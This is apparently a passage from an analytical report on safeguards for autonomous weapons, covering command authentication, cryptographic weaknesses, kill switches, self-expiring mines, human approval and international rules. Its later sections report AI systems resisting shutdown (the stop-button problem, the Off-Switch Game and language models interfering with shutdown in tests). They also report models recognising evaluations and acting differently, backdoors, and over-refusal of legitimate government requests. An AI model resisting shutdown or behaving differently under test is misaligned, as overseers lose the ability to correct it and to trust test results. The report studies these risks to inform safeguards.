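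Weapons makers had little excuse for not knowing about the problem, because HACMS ran during the same years as the weapons tests that GAO reviewed.

### New weaknesses in cryptography

Authentication and the HACMS proofs both assume that nobody can forge a tag or a signature. In 2026, AI systems began finding weaknesses in the mathematics behind that assumption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Neither attack affected any system in use.

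A more prominent result followed on November 30, when Anthropic released four papers containing results that its AI model Claude had found. Many present signature schemes would fail against a large quantum computer, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved replacements. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA is for signatures and so is more relevant to signed orders and updates. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one of the papers describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack these two standards, while the other three support the security of lattice systems.

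The attack is far from practical. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the weakest versions of the two standards, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers. Older attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are out of reach.

These lattices are built from *k* blocks of size *n*. For a fixed *k*, the new attack's running time grows roughly as *n* to the power of log *n*, much more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible. Making the blocks larger would therefore add less security than expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and are made stronger by raising *k*, so the result does not directly break them.

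CIRG expects the attack to improve. It advises organisations to continue the transition, choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards, but wants organisations to move to them faster.

On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of military and classified networks to speed up their transition immediately. The next day a British official confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption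 threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They are not publishing the methods, and nobody has officially named the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any weapon relies on those algorithms. Both companies have moved their own systems' transition to post-quantum cryptography forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests they expect the problem to arrive before quantum computers mature. Eight technology companies, including these two, had already endorsed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

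### Weapons that stay in service for decades

Much of the public concern is about enemies who record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. This matters for military secrets but much less for orders. Someone who learns in 2040 how to forge today's signatures cannot change what a drone did in 2026, but can forge orders or software updates for any weapon that still trusts the old signature scheme.

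*Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some of these schemes may be difficult or impossible to replace after purchase. The agency singles out firmware signatures and the "hardware root of trust", the part of a device that checks whether its first program is genuine. If a manufacturer has fixed the scheme permanently in a chip, an owner can change it only by replacing the chip. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the same danger for equipment that governments are buying now.

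A simple calculation illustrates why service life matters. Suppose a signature scheme has a 1% chance each year of becoming forgeable. For a missile that stays in service for 30 years without a change of scheme, the chance that this happens during its lifetime is:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

For a drone that an army uses within three months, the risk is about 0.25%. If the missile accepted an order only when it carried valid signatures from two unrelated schemes, each with the same 26% risk, the chance of both failing would be about 7%. That assumes the schemes fail independently, which is doubtful if the same AI systems are working on both. The 1% annual risk is invented, and the real figure is harder to estimate after a year in which AI companies found several new weaknesses.

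Long-lived weapons could also rely on shared secret keys for some orders. Quantum computers threaten these keys much less than they threaten most current signature schemes, and an army with a few hundred guarded missiles can manage the keys. Managing shared keys for millions of cheap drones would be difficult, but the drones do not last long, and the next batch can have a new signature scheme.

New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Under American law, these systems include computers that are an integral part of a weapon. Sources differ on the deadline for existing federal equipment. Otto gives 2030 for the whole transition, while Matishak and Martin give 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures in the most important systems, and 2035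 for everything else.

The deadlines may be hard to meet. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out that the NSA's "immediate" steps will take months or years, and that only 16 implementations of the new algorithms had the required federal certification in September. It also warns that installing them on equipment that cannot yet handle them would cause outages. On a weapon, a botched change of keys could leave the operators unable to command it, even without an attack. The NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap for equipment that cannot be upgraded yet. Some older weapons may lack the memory or processing power even for that, and their owners will have to replace the electronics, keep the weapons off networks or retire them early.

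## Kill switches, expiry and limits on where a weapon can go

Authentication doesn't help when a weapon is following a genuine but badly written order, or attacking the wrong targets because of a fault. In those cases, the owner needs a way to stop it.

The term "kill switch" covers four mechanisms. A remote stop order is a message telling the weapon to stop. With renewable permission, operators keep sending a signal that allows the weapon to continue, and the weapon stops if it doesn't receive the signal for a set time. A time limit is a clock inside the weapon that ends the mission after a set number of minutes or days, regardless of any signals it receives. A geographic limit is a boundary stored in the weapon's software, beyond which it may not attack. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 calls for American autonomous weapons to stay within limits on both time and area.

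A time limit is probably the hardest of the four to defeat from a distance, because jamming the command link does not affect a clock. A geographic limit also works without the link, but it depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position. If false satellite signals shift that estimate by 10 kilometres, the boundary shifts by the same distance. A weapon that navigates by motion sensors alone has to allow for their growing error. If the error could grow by 2 kilometres an hour (an illustrative figure), after three hours the weapon should not attack anything within 6 kilometres of the boundary. Someone who has the weapon in a workshop may also be able to remove the limit, as the Russian developers of the "1001" software did with DJI's restrictions on where its drones can fly. Fuel also limits how far the weapon can go, less precisely than a set boundary, but false signals cannot extend that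 limit.

Weapons stop in different ways. A ground robot can stand still and a mine can deactivate, but an aircraft has to come down somewhere. A Shahed drone weighs about 200 kilograms, so it could kill someone on the ground even with its warhead disarmed. A drone should therefore stop attacking at once and, if its navigation still works, fly to an empty area to land or crash.

### When the weapon loses contact

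Jamming can block the stop order to a weapon that is set to carry on after losing contact, and it can disarm one that is set to stop. No setting avoids both problems, because the signal is absent whether an enemy is jamming it, the radio has broken or the operators want the weapon to stop. A weapon could also be set to attack whatever is near when it loses contact.

| On losing contact, the weapon | Effect of jamming | Who bears the risk | Where the rule fits best |
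|---|---|---|---|
| Continues its mission | Blocks the stop order | People near the target, if the situation has changed or the weapon is faulty | Short flights to a fixed military target that a person has chosen |
| Stops attacking | Disarms the weapon | The soldiers who were relying on it | Long searches, weapons with many rounds, places with civilians |
| Attacks whatever is near | Moves the strike to wherever the weapon is | Whoever happens to be there | Almost nowhere |

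One Ukrainian official described the drones over Kyiv in December as following something like the third rule. Such a rule discourages defenders from jamming, because jamming might move a strike from a bridge to a block of flats. But this deterrent depends on putting civilians in danger, and the law of war prohibits attacks not directed at a specific military target.

The choice between continuing and stopping depends on how likely the weapon is to attack the wrong target and how bad that would be. Let *p* be the chance that its next attack is wrong, *V* the military value of a correct attack and *H* the harm of a wrong one, on the same scale. Stopping is better when:

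*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *V*, or equivalently *p* > *V* ÷ (*V* + *H*)

If a wrong attack does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the weapon should stop whenever *p* is above 10%. *p* may be tiny for a missile seconds away from a warship on the open sea, but it could be large, and its value may be unknown, for a drone that has been searching a town for hours.

This formula leaves out the enemy's response. An enemy who learns that losing contact disarms a weapon has more reason to jam it. The formula also leaves out who decides. Most of the losses from stopping fall on the army that sets the rule, while much of the harm from continuing falls on civilians, who have no say. Armies under heavy jamming will therefore tend to let their weapons continue more often than they should under the formula.

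Renewable permission allows a compromise, because its length can vary. In the earlier example, 50 weapons each make one wrong attack a minute. If permission lapses after five minutes, they can make at most 250 wrong attacks after the last renewal, and jamming cannot raise that number. But five minutes of jamming is enough to disarm all 50. If permission lasts 15 minutes, the enemy has to jam for three times as long, but the maximum rises to 750 wrong attacks.

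An army can also set different rules for different actions. Scharre's "fail-safe" rule allows a drone without contact to still attack approved targets, so jamming removes only part of the drone's usefulness.

### A remote switch is also a target

A remote stop order adds a vulnerability, because anyone who can forge it can disarm the weapon. An enemy could use a switch meant to halt a whole fleet in an emergency to disarm that fleet in battle. Viasat's attackers similarly used the company's own management system against its customers.

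A forged stop order is usually less dangerous than a forged order to attack. Designers can keep it that way by giving the stop order its own key, which cannot steer, fire or restart anything. They can also split the fleet into groups with separate keys. If 1,000 weapons are in 20 equal groups, an enemy who steals one key can stop only 50 of them. But the owner then has to guard 20 keys and send 20 orders in an emergency, and cannot stop a group whose key is lost. Designers of nuclear weapons face the same conflict, because their weapons must always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise.

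### Switches in exported weapons

A weapon's users might worry about its supplier having access to a kill switch, as well as an enemy. In 2014 Islamic State captured Mosul, in Iraq, along with three divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment that included helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. The United States then bombed weapons it had supplied. That year, in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed that a tank or missile stop working on a certain date unless it received a coded "renew" signal from a satellite. He also mentioned another analyst's idea of supplying Syrian rebels with anti-aircraft missiles that would not work outside the region.

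A stolen phone's kill switch relies on phone masts, which battlefields lack. In Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, Zittrain suggested that the technology for directing drones securely from thousands of miles away might work instead. If a tank needed a renewal signal to keep working, a long interval between renewals would also help, because an enemy would have to block the signal for weeks to disarm it.

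Zittrain considered three parties that could hold the kill switch. The army that received the weapons could hold it and disable any it lost. The supplying government could hold it instead, but this would make the weapons a service rather than a product, and many buyers would go elsewhere. Or the UN Security Council could hold it and use it only after a vote, although its members would usually disagree.

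He raised several objections himself. The switch might fail when needed or, worse, an enemy might hack it. Tanks start without a key because crews can too easily lose one in battle. Exporters might also sell more weapons if they felt sure of controlling them later, which would leave everyone worse off if captors learned to bypass the switches. That last objection seems especially serious for tanks, since an armed group that holds one for months has plenty of time to replace its electronics. The following April he told Marketplace (2015), "I probably shouldn't have called them kill switches."

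In early 2025, a rumour spread that the United States already had such a switch in the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025) treats the switch as a myth and links the rumour's spread to tensions between Europe and the United States over NATO and Ukraine. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that two American allies had publicly said they were reconsidering which fighters they would need. On March 18, the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme stated, "There is no kill switch." Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, posted the denial on its website in *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*.

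Nobody has published evidence of a kill switch in the F-35. A seller's denial can't prove that there isn't one, but the United States would hardly need one. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* points out that the manufacturers have kept key data rights, which give them some control over the aircraft after the sale. *If there is a ‘kill switch’ in the F-35* (2025), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, quotes RUSI's Justin Bronk as saying that complete independence from the Americans would probably take "a decade of vast investment". Such dependence works much like renewable permission, only more slowly. If the supplier withheld parts and updates, the aircraft would eventually be grounded without a stop order.

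### Whether a supplier can switch off an AI model

The same question reached the American courts in 2026 in a dispute over Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, insisted on the right to "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On March 3, Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

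The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael argues that Anthropic, the supplier of Claude, could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch and could not see how the Pentagon used the model, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, a deployed model is static, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. To make changes, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before use.

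The government then changed its argument. In a declaration of March 17, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. In later filings, the government said that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the threat was a "poisoned" update.

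Two courts reached different results under different laws. On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic, finding no "articulable basis" to suspect that it would commit covert sabotage. The judge noted that many suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority answered the kill-switch argument by noting that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority also held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The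 dissenting judge thought the law covered deceptive sabotage but not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court's record in similar cases suggests it will probably agree.

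The published evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow technical question, since the company apparently cannot switch off a copy of Claude running on the military's systems. Updates do pose a risk, and testing might not catch a well-hidden backdoor. But that risk applies to any supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models. A weapon that relied on a model running on the supplier's computers would be different, because the supplier could change the model or cut it off at any time.

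Users can also lose a service because the model refuses their requests, without anyone using a kill switch. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggests that the refusals were malicious.

### Landmines that expire

Some weapons stay out of contact for so long that nobody could send them a stop order. Vignard asks whether such a weapon could at least shut itself down safely. It could do so only if its designers had built in a rule for it. The law on mines has required such rules since 1907, when a Hague convention banned unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them.

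The 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter over an area. At most 10% of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it go dead, such as a battery that runs down, so that at most one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the backup fails in 1% of mines, the two mechanisms together just meet the limit:

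10% × 1% = 0.1%, or one in 1,000

Of 10,000 mines, 1,000 fail to explode on time, and the backup disables all but 10 of those. Together, the two mechanisms are 99.9% reliable, although neither is that reliable alone.

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the mechanisms fail independently. That's fairly reasonable for an explosive timer and a dying battery. It is not for two programs that read the same clock. Suppose the main mechanism still fails in 10% of cases and the backup in 1%, but half of the backup's failures come from a clock fault that stops both. Both then fail together through the clock in 0.5% of cases, and by coincidence in about 0.05%:

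0.5% + (9.5% × 0.5%) ≈ 0.55%

That leaves 55 live mines out of 10,000 instead of 10, even though neither mechanism has become less reliable when tested separately.

Having different people write the two programs only partly protects against both failing at once. Knight and Leveson (1986) compared 27 versions of one program that students at two universities had written separately. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. A battery that runs down is therefore a better backup for a software timer than a second software timer.

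Results in the field can also differ from the calculation. During the 1991 Gulf War, American forces scattered nearly 118,000 self-destructing mines. At the failure rate the Pentagon claimed, about 12 should have been left unexploded, but GAO reported in 2002 that a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait had found more than a thousand. Some may never have armed, and many probably had dead batteries, so they might not have counted against a limit like the protocol's, although someone still had to clear them.

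A time limit suits autonomous weapons well. A loitering munition's mission lasts hours rather than weeks, so a short limit does little to reduce its military usefulness. But the limit does not prevent mistakes before it expires. Most of the world's governments later banned anti-personnel mines altogether, including those that destroy themselves, because an active mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. An autonomous weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bus has the same problem until its time limit expires.

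### Machines with a reason to avoid being stopped

The four mechanisms rely on the assumption that nothing in the weapon works against them. Colijn and Podar doubt this and describe a "stop button problem", in which an AI system resists shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its mission. In their invented example, commanders recall an autonomous unit after a situation has calmed. The unit's objective is to "defend at all costs", so it treats the recall as conflicting with that objective and carries on.

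Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed the problem mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their model, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only an estimate. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If it waits, the person will allow the action when *U* is positive and switch the robot off when *U* is negative.

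Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Switching itself off is worth 0. The other two choices are worth, on average:

Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better because the person will prevent the bad outcome, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even though its only objective is the value of the action and it has no rule about obedience. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, and it has no reason to let the person decide.

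People also make mistakes. If the person wrongly blocks good actions 10% of the time, waiting is worth only 9 to the certain robot, so it now has a reason to disable the switch. The uncertain robot can tolerate more error. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting at once if *e* is below 40%.

The result depends on the robot having the right kind of uncertainty. A robot that is confident in a wrong estimate will behave like the certain one, and trained models are often confident in wrong answers. The game also assumes a machine that tries to do what people want, which a misaligned machine may not do. It explains why designers might want a machine to remain unsure of its goals, but not how to train one.

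In tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. These results have little bearing on the weapons in use today. A model that only labels images does not make plans that a stop order could disrupt, and separate, ordinary software handles the order. If a weapon using such a model fails to stop, the likely causes are jamming, a fault, or a design that gives its operators no way to reach it.

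Resistance to shutdown would matter much more in a weapon directed by a language model, like the system Scout AI demonstrated in February. Even without solving the training problem, an army could reduce the danger by keeping the stop mechanism out of the planner's reach. For example, a simple timer could cut power to the firing circuit, with no connection that would let the planner reset it. OpenAI's agents got around repairs easily, which is a good reason to make that separation physical rather than rely on software alone.

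## Human approval, testing and the rules that require safeguards

A stop order or a time limit reduces the harm once a weapon has started attacking the wrong targets. Requiring a person to approve each attack might prevent even the first wrong one, but it would make the weapon semi-autonomous rather than autonomous in the sense used here.

### The person as a fail-safe

In Scharre's view, human approval helps against hacking and design failures alike, because a person can notice that something makes no sense, whatever has gone wrong in the software. His clearest example, which involved neither a hacker nor a broken part, is from April 17, 1999, when two American jets went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched a guided weapon at coordinates from headquarters, and an officer in the jet steered it using video from its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed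 what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed an Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

A weapon that needs human approval to fire can still carry out other steps automatically. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, finds its targets and marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft automatically. A person must then confirm that the target is a rocket or mortar round before the gun fires.

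The benefit depends on how many of the machine's mistakes the person catches:

wrong attacks = wrong targets proposed × share the person fails to catch

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. A person who catches 80% of the errors lets 10 wrong attacks through, while a person who catches only 20% lets 40 through.

Scharre's main wartime evidence is the Patriot. People were involved in both fatal shootdowns in 2003, but they could then halt the system. He argues that a fully autonomous version might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft. That is plausible for the loss of the Tornado, since other aircraft could have met the same loose criteria. But the second shootdown came ten days later, after commanders had put the launchers on standby so that people could check before anything fired. The Patriot record is better evidence that people can end a series of errors than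 that they can prevent one.

### Why people approve wrong attacks

People often defer to a machine's advice even when it is worthless. Holbrook and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of aerial pictures, each marked as showing enemies or civilians, and then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, the 135 laboratory participants changed their answer 58% of the time, and the 423 online participants did so 67% of the time.

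The participants were not soldiers and did not know that the advice was random, and the task was hard enough to make a second opinion worth considering. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about trained crews, but the experiment shows how easily confident advice from a machine can change an unsure person's decision.

More recent experiments outside the military point the same way. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they found, which took extra work. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result in discussing automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

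Training does not fully stop people from accepting wrong advice from AI. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave diagnostic advice from a language model to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73%, while those who received advice with no planted errors scored 85%. The trial was small, but its result is troubling for armies that rely on training to keep operators alert.

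Time pressure makes careful checking harder. According to +972 Magazine, Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender program suggested, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 people on Lavender's list in about 206 hours. The army disputes the magazine's account. Scharre's favourite comparison is with chess teams that combine a person and a computer, but he notes that when players had only 30 to 60 seconds for each move, the person added nothing and could make the team worse.

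An enemy can also falsify what the operator sees. Stuxnet did this to Iran's engineers, and American testers have gained control of operators' screens. In the example above, an operator shown a convincing false picture would catch none of the 50 errors. A second view from a sensor with separate software and a separate link would help if the operator has time to compare the two.

Human approval also requires a working communications link. If jamming cuts the link, the weapon has to wait or rely on an earlier approval, which covers only what was visible when it was given. In Serbia, an officer who approved the target at launch and then lost the video would have been unable to save the church.

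### What testing can show

Repeated trials can estimate ordinary error. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a weapon picks a wrong target in fewer than one search in 10,000 takes about 30,000 searches without an error:

3 ÷ 30,000 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

The amount of testing needed to show that a failure is rare soon becomes impractical. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A computer can simulate a weapon's searches much faster, but only under the conditions that people thought to include.

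Such an estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to cause the error. Even if a design flaw appears only under conditions that normally occur in one mission in 100,000, an enemy who discovers those conditions may be able to create them every time.

Hostile testing, in which a team plays the enemy, looks for such conditions directly. It can prove that a weakness exists, as the GAO's findings illustrate, but failure to find one proves little. Two teams working separately allow a rough estimate of what remains. Suppose the first finds 20 weaknesses, the second finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so it probably found about half of all of them:

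20 × 25 ÷ 10 = 50

Together the teams found 35 weaknesses, which leaves about 15 undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. A patient enemy can spend years looking for the difficult ones.

Both methods fail if the system behaves differently during tests than in use, which even ordinary software can do. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by measuring cars in normal driving.

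Language models can recognise tests without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) checked this with 1,000 samples from tests and real use. Given one sample of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well do better. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it than in real use. A backdoor in an image-recognition model can cause the same difference if its trigger never appears in the test images.

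To help catch a weapon that behaves differently in tests, an army could fly it on real patrols with its firing circuit disconnected in a way the software could not detect, then compare its choices with those it made in tests. Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating in a similar way. This is only a partial remedy, because it would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger the enemy had not yet used.

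### Using different software across a fleet

Varied software limits how many weapons one fault or attack can affect. Suppose an army has 1,000 weapons and each program has a 1% chance of a disastrous failure during a year. With one program, there is a 1% chance of losing control of all 1,000. With four independent programs on 250 weapons each, the chance of losing all 1,000 falls to one in 100 million. But the chance that at least one group fails rises:

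1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

The average loss is 10 weapons whether the fleet runs one program or four. Using four makes sense if the main fear is losing the whole fleet, but it could make things worse if a single hijacked weapon could cause a catastrophe, because an enemy could choose the weakest program to attack.

Using four different programs also costs money and leaves fewer trials for each. If the army can afford 30,000 trials, each program gets 7,500. Even with no failures, the upper bound on each program's failure rate would then be 0.04%, instead of 0.01% for a single program tested in all 30,000. Each program also needs its own repairs, and all four must work together.

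In practice the programs are unlikely to be independent. They may share chips, code libraries or training images, and if they all use the same satellite signals, one spoofing transmitter could mislead every group. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Target-recognition models may behave differently, but buying them from several suppliers does not guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

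### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense addresses both attacks and design failures in the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09. Its main technical demands are:

- Testing must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator.
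- Designers must include safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity suited to the harm that a mistaken attack or outside interference could cause.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off.
- A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact must not attack targets that an operator has not already selected.

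The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each attack. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the "appropriate levels" wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the previous version of the directive.

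Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some types are exempt, including certain supervised defences for bases and ships, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

These demands cover the right subjects but set no acceptable error rate, whereas the mines protocol sets a limit of one in 1,000. The White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in September, and no revised text was public by early December.

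### The UN principle and the Geneva drafts

In 2019 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, a state that develops or acquires a new autonomous weapon should consider physical security and other safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". The principle is not legally binding, and a state could satisfy it by considering the safeguards and deciding against them.

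Later drafts gave more detail about design failures than about attacks. In its provisional *Rolling text* (2025), the convention's group of experts (GGE on LAWS) proposed that states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. States should also test weapons realistically, reduce automation bias, and ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time or that it can disable itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement. The draft has no clause on hacking or spoofing, but it prohibits using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. This arguably covers a weapon that its owner knows an enemy can easily redirect.

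By July 2026 the draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC regretted that the draft no longer limited the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That limit would have prevented some specification failures by excluding targets such as a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians by the afternoon.

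The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4. In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said the report kept a requirement for human judgement and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. A commentary on the Chinese website Huxiu reports that the United States and Russia removed demands for predictable and reliable operation and for human review of targets chosen by AI. That account is secondhand, but the South Korean weekly 한겨레21 also reports, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), that wording on human control disappeared. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

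The November review conference did not start those negotiations. Most states had initially backed a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). On the last night, Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". States dropped both and finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They left it to the expert group to recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Russia had argued in September that each state should choose its own form of human control.

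The general law of war applies to these weapons despite the failure in Geneva. But no binding international rule specifically requires protection against hacking, a minimum standard of testing or human approval.

### Whether outsiders can check

Outsiders can verify very little of this. They can count missiles or inspect a mine's self-destruct mechanism, but a drone that waits for approval may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other after an inspection. Wreckage can provide clues, as at the Zaporizhzhia gas station, but only after a deadly attack.

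The American reviews are largely secret. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to make them transparent and limit waivers, and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA. Congress has required reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. This gives Congress some oversight of the Pentagon but gives foreign governments little. Under the Geneva draft of December 2025, states should investigate incidents through their own internal mechanisms. Matthew Rosenquist, writing in Help Net Security, calls instead for international agreements that authorize investigations after an incident.

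In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to check individual attacks. A state would record the sensor data and the operator's commands for each attack, then calculate a short digital fingerprint of the record and deposit it with an international body. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the attack, but it would no longer match the record if anyone altered the record later. After a disputed strike, the state could open that one record to inspectors.

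This would make it hard to invent an approval afterwards, but it would not prove that the original record was accurate, that the operator had looked carefully, or that the screen had shown correct information. A state could also refuse to open the record. The proposal would work best for a government that wants to prove its innocence, which could be useful if its neighbours might mistake a malfunction for an attack.

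### Which safeguard helps against which cause

Each entry below is a judgement based on the evidence above and in earlier sections. "No" means little or no direct protection.

| Safeguard | Jamming | Redirection | Takeover | Sabotage | Specification failure | Misalignment | New weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each attack | No; the weapon must wait | Yes, if the person recognises the wrong target | Only if the intruder cannot forge approval | Yes, if the screen is accurate | Yes, if the person notices | Yes, if the system does not mislead the person | Needs contact and time; people defer to machines |
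| Authenticated commands | No | No | Strong | Stops forged updates, but not a corrupted supplier | No | No | Wrong or lost keys lock out the owner |
| Separated and proven software | No | No | Strong against remote intruders | Limits how far malicious code can reach | No | Can keep a planner away from keys and the stop mechanism | Costly; a proof can rest on a wrong assumption |
| Remote stop order | No; jamming blocks it | Yes, once someone notices | Only if the intruder cannot block it | Yes, if the mechanism is intact | Yes, once someone notices | Yes, if the planner cannot disable it | A forged order can disarm a fleet |
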